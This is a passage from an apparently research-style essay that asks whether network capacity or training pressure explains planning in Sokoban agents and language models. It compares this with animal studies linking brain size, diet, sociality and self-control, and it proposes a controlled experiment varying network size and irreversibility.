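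"Harder" therefore means "too hard for a particular small or partly trained network", so a measure of training pressure already depends partly on network capacity. An agent with more passes or a working memory should do better on medium levels almost by definition. The gain from extra thinking time is probably also larger on medium levels than on typical ones, because the selection favours levels that need more computation.

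Comparing DRC(3,3) with another design on the hard set may be unfair to DRC(3,3), because the set leaves out every level that one DRC(3,3) solved. A new DRC(3,3) with different random starting weights would probably share some, but not all, of that network's weaknesses.

Difficulty measures that don't involve a network, such as board size, the number of boxes and the length of the shortest solution, avoid this circularity. Taufeeque and colleagues used A* search to find the shortest solution to each level, then compared the solution lengths of the levels that agents solved with different amounts of thinking time. Their finding that thinking helps DRC(3,3), but not DRC(1,1), with longer solutions is therefore less circular, although the levels still came from the filtered sets. The generalisation results also avoid the problem when the new levels are unfiltered.

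### How language models learn from text

For language models, the largest difference in training pressure comes from teacher forcing, the practice of having a model predict each word from the correct earlier words, whatever it would have written itself. If *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the words of a text, training raises

log *p*(*x*₁) + log *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) + log *p*(*x*₃ | *x*₁, *x*₂) + …

This sum is compatible with planning. A model that got all these probabilities right would also give the right probability to the whole text, including any early word that depends on a later one. The difficulty Bachmann and Nagarajan identified is in learning these probabilities.

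On a star graph with two paths, a model that uses the Clever Hans cheat has a loss of only log 2, or about 0.69, all of it on one token, the first step. The later tokens could have helped the model learn to trace the path in stages. Once it has learned the cheat, they provide no further training signal, so it has to learn the whole computation from the first step alone.

Planning ahead to choose between "a" and "an" has a similarly small benefit. In Hanna and Ameisen's set of descriptions, 23% called for "an". A model that always gave "an" a 23% probability, without planning, would have an average loss of about 0.54 on the article, so perfect planning could reduce the loss by at most that much. This reduction applies to only one word of the sentence, and most sentences contain no such choice.

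A Sokoban agent has much more at stake. With the replication's rewards, a level solved in 30 moves earns 11 points. If the agent pushes one box into a corner that isn't a target, it can place at most three boxes and is penalized for all 120 moves, so it scores −9 or less. One bad push can therefore lower the score by 20 points.

Training discounts later rewards by 3% per move, so the ten points for finishing a level count as only about 2.2 if the finish is 50 moves away. That still equals the penalty for 22 moves, so it is worth spending some time on a plan that protects the reward.

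Guez and colleagues also trained their Sokoban networks to imitate an expert's moves in positions from the expert's own games. This resembles teacher forcing, because a network never had to deal with the results of its mistakes during training. DRC(3,3) again generalised better than DRC(1,1), although both had similar error rates on small training sets.

The larger network's advantage therefore doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. However, the evaluation measured how well the networks predicted the expert's moves on new levels, which doesn't show whether imitation produced plans. Probing and editing these networks would show how much teacher forcing matters in a task where we already know what a plan looks like.

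### Removing the reward for preparation

*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* changes the training pressure on language models more directly, by removing the reward for pre-caching, or preparing for later words. Let *h*ₛ be the activity at position *s* and ℓₜ the error in the prediction made at position *t*. Ordinary training adjusts *h*ₛ according to

∂ℓₛ/∂*h*ₛ + the sum of ∂ℓₜ/∂*h*ₛ over all later positions *t*.

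Wu and colleagues' "myopic" training adjusts the model's computation at each word only to improve its prediction of the next word, not of later ones. The model can still use earlier activity when it predicts later words. The myopia gap is how much worse this model performs than one trained the ordinary way. If the gap is zero, any earlier activity that helps with later words is a by-product of predicting the next one, as the breadcrumbs hypothesis holds. A large gap means that ordinary training taught the model to prepare for later words.

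A transformer learned to prepare when trained on artificial data designed to reward preparation. Preparation mattered little in small models on natural text, and more in larger ones.

This resembles the experiment that varied the number of Sokoban levels, because it changes the training pressure on models of several sizes. It fits the view that capacity and pressure act together. On that view, training on ordinary text rewards preparation a little at every size, and larger models take more advantage of it. It is also better evidence for an effect of size than rising probe scores, because probes can detect information that a model never uses, and such information wouldn't affect its performance.

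But preparation includes much more than planning. A model might work out early who "she" refers to because several later words depend on it, without having chosen any of those words. The myopia gap measures the value of all this preparation, so it could grow with network size even if planning for particular words did not.

Wu and colleagues also found that myopic models may be unable to use filler tokens, which are meaningless symbols that give a model extra computation before it answers. Filler tokens are language models' closest equivalent to thinking steps. Extra time helps only if training rewarded the network for computing something now that is useful later.

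Each update in DRC training traces the effect of earlier computation on the next 20 moves and uses the agent's own estimate of future reward to account for what comes after. A myopic DRC agent would be a useful comparison, because it should still plan if network capacity alone explains planning.

Reinforcement learning on a language model's own output should also increase the pressure, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes. The earlier comparisons of models with and without extra training in following instructions don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because that training usually mixes imitation with reinforcement. Testing the same model just before and after reinforcement learning, with edits as well as probes, would show that effect more clearly.

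### Fifty moves and a few words

A probe can predict over 90% of the pushes that DRC(3,3) will make 50 moves later. Qwen-3's 14B model has more than 10,000 times as many parameters, yet it seldom prepares its wording for a word several tokens ahead. This contrast refutes one strong version of the capacity explanation, that only a very large network can plan far ahead. Too many other things differ between the two networks to conclude that training pressure explains the contrast.

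The numbers measure different things. The Sokoban probe predicts which way a box will leave a square, regardless of when it leaves. A similar test for text would predict whether a certain word will appear at some later point, which is easier than predicting the word in a particular position. When Bush and colleagues tried to predict which action their agent would take in exactly *n* steps, for *n* up to ten, their probes barely beat the control.

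The 50-move figure also reflects only what probes can read, and it excludes the first five moves of each level, when the plan is still forming. The conclusion about Qwen-3 comes from a stricter test, in which edits had to change the wording. The Sokoban edits that redirected a whole route are a fairer comparison with that test, but they were mostly made on simple levels built for the purpose.

Planning is also easier in Sokoban than in writing text. The agent sees the whole board, nothing moves unless it acts, and it has four possible moves. A box's route determines most of the steps between pushes, so a plan that covers 50 moves may contain far fewer decisions. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, usually with some randomness, so one unexpected word can make an early plan for a sentence out of date.

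The networks also differ in architecture and training. DRC(3,3)'s memory has the same layout as the board, so it can extend a path by copying a value to the next square. A language model has no such map of the sentence it is about to write. It also needs one less, because it can look back at the earlier text when it reaches a rhyme, and it can write out a plan in words if it has room. DRC(3,3) trained on a single game for two billion moves, while Qwen-3 trained on text of every kind, where planning several words ahead may rarely improve a prediction.

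Training pressure probably accounts for part of the contrast, because a Sokoban agent loses much more by failing to look ahead. To measure that part, researchers would have to train the same kind of network on the same task with and without the pressure, at several sizes, and test each one with edits. Guez and colleagues' imitation experiment in Sokoban and the myopic models in language come closest to this, but neither included the edits.

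## What animal studies claim about selection pressure, brain size and planning

Biologists can't rerun evolution under a different pressure, so they compare existing species. This work often merges two claims. The first is that some demand, such as finding scattered food or living in a stable group, selects for larger brains. The second is that a larger brain gives an animal more flexible control of its behaviour, such as the ability to resist a tempting response. The evidence for both is pressure–capacity correlations, which are statistical links across species between a demand and brain size, or between brain size and scores on a cognitive test.

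Either claim could be true without the other. Life in daylight might favour larger visual areas, and therefore larger brains, without improving impulse control. Larger brains might improve impulse control even if they evolved for a different reason in every lineage.

### Food and company

According to the ecological hypothesis, large brains help animals to find and process food that is hard to obtain. Leaves are easy to find, but fruit grows in patches, ripens at certain times and often has a protective skin. *The lemur baseline* (2020), a study of lemur cognition, lists abilities that such food might select for, including remembering where and when it is available and extracting it skilfully. Fruit also provides more energy than leaves, and brain tissue uses a lot of energy. A rich diet might therefore allow a large brain to evolve without being the reason it evolved.

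The social hypothesis starts from the difficulty of keeping a group together. Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates*, contrast herds with the stable groups of monkeys and apes. Members of a herd drift apart when some want to rest and others want to feed. A stable group stays together only if hungry animals sometimes stop eating and tired ones sometimes get up. Its members must also avoid needless fights, which could split the group or bring in a rival's allies. In field experiments on wild hamadryas baboons, males did not challenge a rival for his female if she showed close interest in him, even when they knew from experience that they could beat him.

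Dunbar and Shultz also compared 25 baboon study sites and found that groups were more likely to fragment when they were larger and when they travelled further each day. This supports the first step of the argument, that large groups are harder to hold together, but it doesn't show that holding them together requires a larger brain.

### Why related species are not independent data points

Chimpanzees and bonobos both have large brains and do well on tests of inhibition. They probably inherited much of this from a common ancestor, so counting them as two separate cases would exaggerate the evidence. The same problem affects every pair of related species, including any two primates.

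Suppose that a researcher wants to predict brain size from body size and group size:

brain size = *a* + *b* × body size + *c* × group size + error.

Ordinary regression assumes that the errors for different species are unrelated. The usual correction, phylogenetic generalised least squares, assumes that two species have similar errors in proportion to the evolutionary history they share. It multiplies this expected similarity by *λ*, which it estimates from the data. If *λ* is 0, the method treats species as independent, and if *λ* is 1, it treats them as being as similar as they would be if the trait had drifted at random along the branches of the family tree. Two species whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 provide about as much information about an average as 2 / (1 + 0.9), or 1.05, independent species.

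This correction keeps one large-brained family from counting as many separate successes. It can't show whether group size caused brain size or the reverse, and it can't remove the influence of an unmeasured third factor.

### Which pressures go with larger brains

For about twenty years the social hypothesis was the leading explanation of primate brain size, mainly because species that live in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex, the folded outer part of the brain, relative to the rest of it. But some of its support was contradictory. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size* (2017), Alex DeCasien describes two earlier studies of mating systems, one of which found the largest brains in monogamous species and the other in species where several males and females mate. Both results were presented as support for the social hypothesis, since either system could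 count as the more complex one.

The two studies had used different species, so DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) assembled a much larger sample for *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*. After correcting for body size and shared ancestry, they found that fruit-eaters have larger brains than leaf-eaters. Neither group size nor mating system predicted brain size. The result fits both versions of the ecological hypothesis, because fruit is harder to find than leaves and also supplies more energy.

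Powell, Isler and Barton (2017), in *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates*, tested how far such results depend on the data. They ran the same analysis on two primate behaviour datasets, Isler's own and one from Nunn and van Schaik, each covering more than 100 species. Both analyses used the same brain volumes, so only the data on how the animals live differed. The variables tested were home range size, group size, diet (leaves or other food), daytime or night-time activity, and life on the ground or in trees. The table shows which of these had a statistically significant link with brain size after correction for body mass and ancestry.

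| Species included | Isler's data | Nunn and van Schaik's data |
|---|---|---|
| All available | Home range, daytime activity | Home range |
| Same species in both | Diet | Home range |
| No species in common | Diet | None |

The best predictors of brain size changed with the source of the behavioural data, even when the species, brain measurements and statistical method stayed the same. Home range was the most consistent predictor. It appeared in all seven of the best-fitting models for the full data, while group size appeared in two. Much of the evidence for the social hypothesis rests on a small collection of brain measurements from 1981. When Powell and colleagues kept only the species in that collection, the best models included group size and diet, whichever behavioural data they used.

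Part of the instability comes from reducing each species to one number. Group size in a single population of yellow baboons ranged from 8 to 44, and home range varies about a hundredfold across baboon populations. The behavioural effects are also small. Body mass alone accounted for 77% of the variation in brain size in one collection and 73% in the other, and adding all five behavioural variables raised this to only 80% and 75%. Powell and colleagues don't conclude that home range is the true cause, because fruit-eaters need to range more widely, which makes home range hard to separate from diet.

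Supporters of the social hypothesis have replied that group life creates the need for a large brain and a fruit diet merely supplies the energy for it. Powell and colleagues point out that brain size should then correlate more strongly with diet than with home range, which isn't what they found. The dispute has continued. Diet appeared in every best-fitting primate model in *Why big brains?* (2021), which also found links between brain volume and two measures of sociality. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) reached the conclusion in its title using a method that estimates adaptation and shared ancestry together.

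Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of brain measure. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, combined the results of 44 published analyses of primate brains. Sociality, cooperation and cognitive performance correlated with absolute brain volume and neocortex size. Diet and life history, such as age at maturity, correlated with relative brain size, which is brain size compared with that expected for the animal's body size. DeCasien's and Powell's groups both corrected for body size, so if this is right, they were likely to find ecology more important.

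The distinction is useful, but the synthesis is weaker evidence than the number 44 suggests. Too few papers reported the size of their effects, so Shultz and Dunbar combined *p*-values, giving more weight to studies with more species. A *p*-value measures how surprising a result would be if there were no link, not how strong the link is. Shultz and Dunbar also acknowledge that studies that find no link are less likely to report a *p*-value. Many of the analyses presumably reuse the same species and brain measurements, so agreement between them may not be independent evidence.

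### Large brains in solitary animals

Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish allow a test in animals only distantly related to primates. They have some of the largest brains among invertebrates for their body size, yet most live alone, breed once and die young, so they have little chance to learn from one another. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) compared 79 species.

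Basava and colleagues took their predictions from a mathematical model in which a larger brain uses more energy but stores more useful knowledge, which helps an animal survive and breed. When animals learn mainly by themselves, as they do in most versions of the model, brains grow largest where the environment is rich enough to make individual learning worthwhile. Basava and colleagues registered their predictions before testing them and found that species in shallow water and on the seafloor had larger brains. They found no link between brain size and their measures of sociality.

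The study doesn't claim that these habitats caused the larger brains, since other models could make the same predictions. Depth and life on the seafloor are also only rough measures of how much food an environment offers and how hard that food is to get. The negative result for sociality is limited evidence because nearly every species in the group is solitary, which leaves little variation to study. The study does show that group living isn't necessary for a large brain.

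Results from other animals are mixed. Among African mole-rats and reptiles, solitary species have larger brains than social ones, while the whales and dolphins with the largest brains live in mid-sized groups. Basava and colleagues also cite a recent meta-analysis, based mostly on studies of mammals and birds, that found a positive link overall between sociality and cognition.

### Brain volume and self-control

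None of these brain-size comparisons shows what a larger brain lets an animal do. In the largest direct test, MacLean, Hare and colleagues (*The Evolution of Self-Control*, 2014) gave two tasks to 567 animals from 36 species, 23 of them primates.

In the cylinder task, an animal first learns to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then replaces the tube with a transparent one, and for ten trials the animal has to go to the end instead of reaching straight for the food it can see. In the A-not-B task, the animal finds food in container A three times, then watches the experimenter put food there and move it to container B. Each animal had only one such trial, and passed if it searched B first.

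Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success. It accounted for 43% to 60% of the variation between species on the cylinder task and on a combined score for both tasks. Relative brain volume accounted for only 3% of the variation in the combined score. Among primates alone, the figures were 55% to 68% for absolute volume and 18% to 30% for relative volume.

Brain volume strongly predicted A-not-B scores only when MacLean and colleagues left out Asian elephants, which had the largest brains and the lowest score. Among the 13 non-primate species, brain volume predicted success on the cylinder task but not on A-not-B, with or without elephants.

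Larger animals have larger brains, so body size might explain the result. MacLean and colleagues compared brain volume and body mass as predictors, using a standard measure of model fit on which a difference of 2 is the usual threshold for preferring one model. Brain volume fit better by 3.12 among primates but by only 0.77 across all species, so the data for all species can hardly distinguish the effect of a large brain from that of a large body.

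MacLean and colleagues also tested the two hypotheses about pressure, using primates only. Neither group size nor the share of fruit in the diet predicted self-control. Dietary breadth, the number of kinds of food a species eats, strongly predicted it, even after accounting for brain volume. The researchers suggest that flexible animals are better at exploiting new foods when the usual ones are scarce, and that a broad diet could help meet the energy needs of a large brain.

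These results make it hard to combine the two claims and conclude that a demand for foraging skill enlarged the brain, which then improved self-control. DeCasien and colleagues found that fruit-eaters have large brains for their body size. But relative brain size was a poor predictor of self-control, and eating more fruit didn't predict it at all. The two claims also rest on different measures of both diet and the brain.

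### Crows that match apes

Only seven of the 36 species were birds, and none was a crow or raven. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) reports results on the cylinder task for 5 ravens, 10 New Caledonian crows and 10 jackdaws, all members of the crow family. The table compares them with some of the primates that MacLean and colleagues tested.

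| Species | Correct trials | Brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100% | 368.4 |
| Raven | 100% | 14.5 |
| Jackdaw | 97% | 5.2 |
| Capuchin monkey | 95.9% | 66.6 |
| Gorilla | 94.4% | 490.4 |
| New Caledonian crow | 92% | 7.3 |
| Rhesus macaque | 80% | 89.0 |

A jackdaw scored slightly higher than a gorilla, though its brain is about one ninety-fourth the size. Absolute brain volume therefore can't explain differences between groups as distantly related as birds and apes. Within birds, however, it predicted scores better than relative brain volume did.

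One proposed alternative to measuring brain volume is counting neurons. MacLean and colleagues had already suggested that larger brains might help because they contain more neurons, which could form new specialised networks. In primates, the number of neurons rises in proportion to brain size, but this relationship differs in other groups of animals. *Bird brains* (Chappell, 2016) describes a study by Olkowicz and colleagues that counted neurons in parrots and songbirds, a group that includes crows. The birds' brains had about twice as many neurons as primate brains of similar size, and a larger share of those neurons was in the forebrain. On this view, brain volume is a misleading measure of capacity when neurons differ in size, much as a network's total parameter count can be.

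A factor of two is not enough by itself, because it would give a raven only as many neurons as a primate with a brain of about 29 cm³, and a chimpanzee's brain is nearly 13 times that size. The larger share of neurons in the raven's forebrain narrows the gap, but a convincing test would need neuron counts and scores from the same wide range of species. Ravens and chimpanzees also both made no mistakes on the cylinder task, so it can't show whether one has better control than the other.

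### What tests of inhibition measure

*Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* (Loyant, Collins and Joly, 2025) reviewed 143 papers and found that the common tests often lack validity (measuring what they are supposed to measure) and reliability (giving consistent results). The cylinder task and its variants were the most popular, appearing in 31.3% of the papers.

Animals can fail the cylinder task simply because they don't understand transparent objects. Kabadayi and colleagues obtained the trial-by-trial results for the seven birds in the original study and found that four species improved over the ten trials, as if they were learning about the tube. The crows, ravens and jackdaws in their own study had all lived with transparent surfaces. MacLean and colleagues reported that earlier experience of cognitive tests made no difference, but such experience isn't the same as experience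 of clear plastic. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?* (2017) raises a similar doubt about parrots, which will wait longer than most animals for a better reward.

The A-not-B task has other problems. New Caledonian crows did better after they were trained to follow human hand movements, so a failure can reflect poor tracking rather than poor inhibition. Kabadayi and colleagues object that searching the middle of the three containers apparently counted as a failure of inhibition, although the animals had never formed a habit of looking there.

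Some evidence suggests that the tests measure something useful. Species' scores on the two tasks were correlated (*r* = 0.53), and primates that did well also had more reports of tool use, innovation and deception in the wild. But success on different inhibition tasks doesn't always reflect a single ability. When Dunbar and Shultz reanalysed results from five tasks that another group had given to the same primate species, the tasks fell into two sets. One set contained A-not-B and waiting for a delayed reward, and the other contained three tasks that involved reaching around an obstacle or past a nearer cup.

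Dunbar and Shultz used this distinction to revive the social hypothesis. They argue that keeping a group together requires an animal to give up something now for a later benefit, an ability that reaching tasks hardly test. They predicted that self-control would correlate with group size and daily travel distance if it serves social life, and with fruit-eating and home range size if it serves foraging. They conclude that self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals or birds.

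Their case depends partly on how they classify the variables. They count daily travel as a social demand because long journeys pull groups apart, whereas *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions to social and foraging challenges in primates* (2024) treats it as an ecological one. Their main datasets cover only 7 to 18 primate species, and they didn't correct for shared ancestry, on the grounds that earlier studies had found it made no difference. But MacLean and colleagues, whose scores they reuse, found that closely related species had more similar scores on most measures, which could matter a good deal with so few species.

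Even a perfect test of inhibition would be weak evidence of planning. The cylinder task only requires an animal to suppress one movement and make another that it has already practised on the opaque tube. Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, objects that MacLean and colleagues measured only one form of inhibition. He reserves the term self-control for choosing a better but delayed reward over an immediate one. Such a choice is closer to planning because the later reward affects what the animal does now. But an animal can pass a test of this kind by learning that waiting brings a better reward, without working out any sequence of actions in between.

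## Whether results from trained networks can test the animal correlations

Evolution changes the size of brains, but engineers fix the size of a network before they train it. A Sokoban agent can't add a layer, however hard its levels are. Ordinary training runs can therefore test whether size or pressure leads to planning, but they can't test whether pressure leads to size, as biologists do when they first claim that some demand enlarged the brain.

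The direction of cause is also the most uncertain part of the animal data. If species that live in larger groups have larger brains, group life may have selected for larger brains. But González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) point out in *Why did the human brain size evolve?* that brains that grew for some other reason may also have allowed animals to live in larger groups. Cauchoix and Chaine (2016) note in *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?* that biologists have to infer past pressures from present conditions, which may have changed.

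### What corresponds to what

| In animal studies | Closest equivalent in networks | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Brain volume or number of neurons | Parameters, layers or ticks | Engineers set these before training |
| Energy used by the brain | Usually none | An agent's reward doesn't depend on its size |
| Scattered food or changing seasons | Level difficulty, irreversible moves, penalty per step | One game makes far fewer demands than a habitat |
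| Life in a stable group | None in the planning studies | Sokoban agents play alone |
| Evolution, then learning within a lifetime | Training | One process does the work of both |
| Shared ancestry | Shared design and training data | Unrelated models can share data too |
| Tests of inhibition | Edits to a plan | Inhibition doesn't require a plan |

Size probably looks more useful in networks than it would be to an animal, because training does not penalise a larger network for using more energy. A DRC agent earns the same reward for a solved level whether it has one layer or nine, whereas an animal has to feed its whole brain, including any part that brings little benefit.

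It is also unclear whether training corresponds to evolution or to learning in animals. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to evolution, but it adjusts a single network through that network's own experience, which is closer to learning. If agents trained on irreversible levels plan further ahead, the animal equivalent could be that irreversible mistakes select for planning over many generations, or that individuals learn to plan when they face such mistakes. A training run can't distinguish these possibilities. Researchers would need a population of networks that inherit their starting weights but not what their parents learned.

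Experiments on existing Sokoban agents can't test the social hypothesis, because the agents act alone. In Mini PacMan, ghosts chase the agent, but the agent doesn't have to keep a group together or avoid offending a rival's allies. Language models learn from text that people wrote for one another, but nobody reacts to the models' predictions during the main phase of training.

Finally, the best animal data concern inhibition, which may require only a very small brain. *Fish perform like mammals and birds in inhibitory motor control tasks* reports that the brain of a guppy, a small tropical fish, is more than 100 times smaller than that of any species in MacLean and colleagues' comparison. Yet the review *Inhibitory control in teleost fish* reports that guppies did about as well as most of those mammals and birds on a version of the cylinder task. A very small network could probably also pass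 such a test. A fair comparison would give animals and networks a similar problem, such as one where an early mistake blocks the only route to a reward.

### Model families as related species

Biologists correct for the fact that related species aren't independent cases, and comparisons of models within one family need a similar correction. These models usually share an architecture and much of their training data, so a quirk in either could affect models of every size.

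Ma and Rui's 14 models, for example, came from only three families. Suppose for illustration that results within a family have a correlation of 0.8 and that the families are independent. For estimating an average, a family of *n* models then provides as much information as *n* / (1 + 0.8(*n* − 1)) independent models. That is about 1.2 for each family, so the 14 models would provide as much information as fewer than four independent models.

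Comparing sizes within a family avoids part of this problem, because traits that all its members share can't explain differences between them. But the result may hold only for that family. Patching the line break worked in Gemma-3-27B and failed in the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, so the effect of size seems to differ between families. A correction that gives each family a different average would not account for this.

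Model families also mix more than most species do. Developers can train a model on the output of a model from another family, and many use overlapping collections of web text. They rarely disclose enough for outsiders to work out what two models share. Researchers can avoid this difficulty by training agents from scratch.

### An experiment with 60 agents

Despite these mismatches, networks allow experiments that nobody can do with primates. Researchers can assign size and training pressure at random, so neither can be caused by the other or by a third factor. They can repeat training from different random starting weights, or seeds, to see how much the outcome depends on chance. They can also edit a plan to see whether behaviour changes to match.

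A Sokoban experiment could use all of these advantages. It would vary network size by giving each layer 8, 16, 32 or 64 channels, while keeping the number of layers and ticks fixed. Doubling the channels roughly quadruples the weights in the recurrent layers. The block that picks the move should be small, so that most of the weights are in the layers that build the plan.

To vary irreversibility, researchers could add an "undo" action that takes back the agent's most recent push. One group of agents could use it without limit and another three times per level. For the last group it would do nothing, so all three groups would still have the same set of actions. With four network sizes, these three groups and five seeds for each combination, the experiment would need 60 agents. If each trained for 250 million moves, as Bush and colleagues' agent did, the total would be 15 billion moves.

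"Undo" also leaves the shortest solution to every level unchanged, because a shortest solution contains no mistakes. Researchers could therefore give all three groups the same levels, and grade those levels by the length of the shortest solution and the number of boxes before training any network. This avoids the circular difficulty grades in existing Sokoban sets.

The outcome has to be causal, such as the share of levels in which writing a longer route into an agent's memory makes the agent take that route, minus the share for random edits of the same size. Bush and colleagues' results for box routes in the third layer would give a score of 76.5 percentage points (80.6 − 4.1). Every agent should be able to solve the test levels by either route, since otherwise a low score could reflect poor play. Researchers should also choose the strength of the edits on separate levels, using the same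 rule for every agent.

The analysis could then use this equation:

planning = *a* + *b* × *S* + *c* × *P* + *d* × *S* × *P* + *f* + error.

*S* is the number of times the channels have doubled, from 0 to 3, so it measures size on a logarithmic scale. *P* is 0 for unlimited undoing, 1 for three undos and 2 for none. So *b* is the effect of each doubling when every push can be undone, *c* is the effect of pressure on the smallest agents, and *d* is how much size and pressure strengthen each other's effects. The family effect, *f*, is the same for all agents of one design.

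Sixty DRC agents can't show how much *f* varies, because they all belong to one family. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with other designs, such as a ResNet, and let *b*, *c* and *d* differ between designs too. The equation also assumes that going from unlimited undos to three adds as much pressure as going from three to none, so researchers should check whether it fits the group with three undos.

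The scores below are invented to show how the explanations differ. The smallest agents have 8 channels and the largest have 64.

| Explanation (invented scores, in points) | Smallest, unlimited undo | Smallest, no undo | Largest, unlimited undo | Largest, no undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity (*b* = 15) | 10 | 10 | 55 | 55 |
| Training pressure (*c* = 20) | 10 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Measurement (all three are 0) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
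| Capacity and pressure combined (*c* = 5, *d* = 8) | 10 | 20 | 10 | 68 |

If the measurement explanation were right, probe accuracy might still rise from, say, 50% to 80% as the agents got larger, while the scores from edits stayed at 10.

Five seeds per combination should be enough to detect a fairly small interaction. Suppose the scores of agents with the same size and training vary only because of the seed, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error of *d* would then be 10 / √50, or about 1.4 points, and the experiment would usually detect a *d* of 4 or more. With only one seed per combination, the standard error would be 3.2 points, and researchers couldn't tell whether a surprising score came from the seed or from an equation that fits badly.

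A clearly positive *d* would suggest a pattern to look for in animals. If extra capacity improves planning mainly where planning is useful, brain size should predict planning more strongly among species whose mistakes are harmful and hard to reverse. Biologists could test this by adding a similar interaction to their regressions, if they had a test of planning that they could use across species.

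### Breeding fish for larger brains

Biologists can also change brain size experimentally in animals that breed quickly. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* describes an experiment that started with three populations of 75 pairs and produced a large-brained and a small-brained line from each. Weighing a guppy's brain requires killing the fish, so the researchers first let each pair produce at least two clutches. They then bred from the offspring of the parents whose brains were largest or smallest for their body length.

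Boussard, Buechel and colleagues (2020) report in *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* that, by the fifth generation, the two kinds of line differed by 15.4% in relative brain size and 11.9% in number of neurons. In earlier tests, large-brained females had done better at a learning task. The biologists Healy and Rowe disputed the conclusion that larger brains improve learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended it in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*.

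Boussard and colleagues tested something closer to flexible behaviour. They trained 96 females to find food under a red or a yellow disc, then switched the rewarded colour ten times, with 30 trials after each switch. An animal that works out the rule (try the other colour when one stops yielding food) should adapt faster with each reversal.

Neither group did. On the last day of the initial training, small-brained fish chose correctly in 93% of trials and large-brained fish in 98%. By the last day of the tenth reversal, these figures had fallen to 63% and 68%. The large-brained fish learned faster within each reversal, and they seemed to remember better. After the two-day break before each switch, they were more likely to choose the colour that had been correct before. This counted as an error, though the fish could not have known that the correct colour had changed.

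A brain about 15% larger therefore seems to help guppies learn and remember without giving them a new strategy. No group of guppies improved from one reversal to the next, so the test can't rule out a larger effect in a species that does learn the rule. The difference in brain size was also small compared with the size differences in network studies, where the largest Qwen3 model has more than 50 times as many parameters as the smallest.

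Researchers have also bred guppies for a larger telencephalon, the front part of the brain, relative to the rest. *Brain morphology correlates of learning and cognitive flexibility in a fish species* reports that in the third generation, males with a larger telencephalon did better on an inhibition task. Females of that generation from the two kinds of line didn't differ in telencephalon size or performance, although individual females with a larger telencephalon tended to do better.

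By the fifth generation, the lines differed by about 10% in telencephalon volume. *Collective decision-making under predator threat is faster in guppy shoals* found that shoals from the large-telencephalon lines reached decisions faster when threatened by a predator. But *Relative telencephalon size does not affect collective motion in the guppy* found no difference in how shoals move together. The effect of size depends on which part grows and what the test requires, as it does with the layers of a DRC agent.

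Breeding for brain size can change other traits, including male sexual traits, so a difference between lines may not come from the brain. A more basic limit is that the researchers selected for brain size directly, so these experiments test whether size affects behaviour, which ordinary training runs can already test in networks. To find out whether a demand enlarges brains, they would have to breed from the fish that cope best with the demand and then weigh their descendants' brains.

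Some experiments come closer to this. Cauchoix and Chaine describe fruit flies bred over 15 generations for how well they learned where to lay their eggs. The lines came to differ markedly in learning and memory, so the next step would be to compare their brains. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* suggests that predators could select for brain size in guppies, though only through females.

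### A model in which brains grow

Mathematical models can test the missing direction, from demand to brain size, without waiting for animals to evolve. *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) models a population of females who divide their energy between the brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body. The brain uses energy to learn and remember skills, and the skills bring in more energy. The energy split at each age can evolve, so brain size is an outcome of the model.

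Females get energy by meeting four kinds of challenge: ecological (alone against nature), cooperative (with a partner against nature), competition between individuals, and competition between groups (with a partner against another pair). González-Forero and Gardner tried many mixtures of these and compared the resulting brains and bodies with real ones. The best match for modern humans was 60% ecological challenges, 30% cooperative challenges and 10% competition between groups, with almost no competition between individuals.

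A higher share of cooperative challenges produced smaller brains, because a female could rely on her partner's skills and put less energy into her own. Competition could start an arms race, but it didn't produce stable, human-sized brains. In some cases, getting energy from large-brained rivals became so difficult that it was better to stop investing in the brain and reproduce early.

These results show what would follow from the model's assumptions. The percentages aren't measurements of how early humans lived; González-Forero and Gardner chose the mixture because it fitted. The skills in the model serve only to obtain energy, so the model leaves out much of Dunbar and Shultz's hypothesis, which is about holding a group together.

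The model also cannot be used to test whether larger brains make animals more capable, because it makes adult skill proportional to brain mass. In a later version, half the brain's energy goes to skills, a kilogram of brain uses 313 megajoules a year, and remembering a terabyte of skill takes 50 megajoules a year. A kilogram of brain therefore supports 0.5 × 313 / 50, or about 3.1 terabytes, whatever the skills are.

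*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) models evolution step by step. In the model, brains evolve to human size even though selection never directly favours larger brains. Selection favours having more mature egg follicles later in life, and females who develop more of these follicles also develop larger brains when the environment is demanding and learning remains useful. A demanding environment can therefore cause larger brains without directly selecting for them, and a correlation between environmental demand and brain size wouldn't reveal this.

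But this result depends heavily on how the model defines success. Every female has the same chance of surviving at each age, and the number of her offspring depends only on her follicles, so a larger brain can't directly help her survive or reproduce. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles call these strong assumptions that later versions could relax. They also find some of the predicted histories unrealistic. In one, the brain of *Homo habilis* swings between 400 grams and almost a kilogram before settling at a realistic size.

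### Evolving networks whose size costs energy

In neuro-evolution, networks can also inherit their size. A program creates a population of networks, keeps the most successful, and combines and mutates them to produce the next generation. Some mutations add or remove connections, so networks can grow or shrink over the generations.

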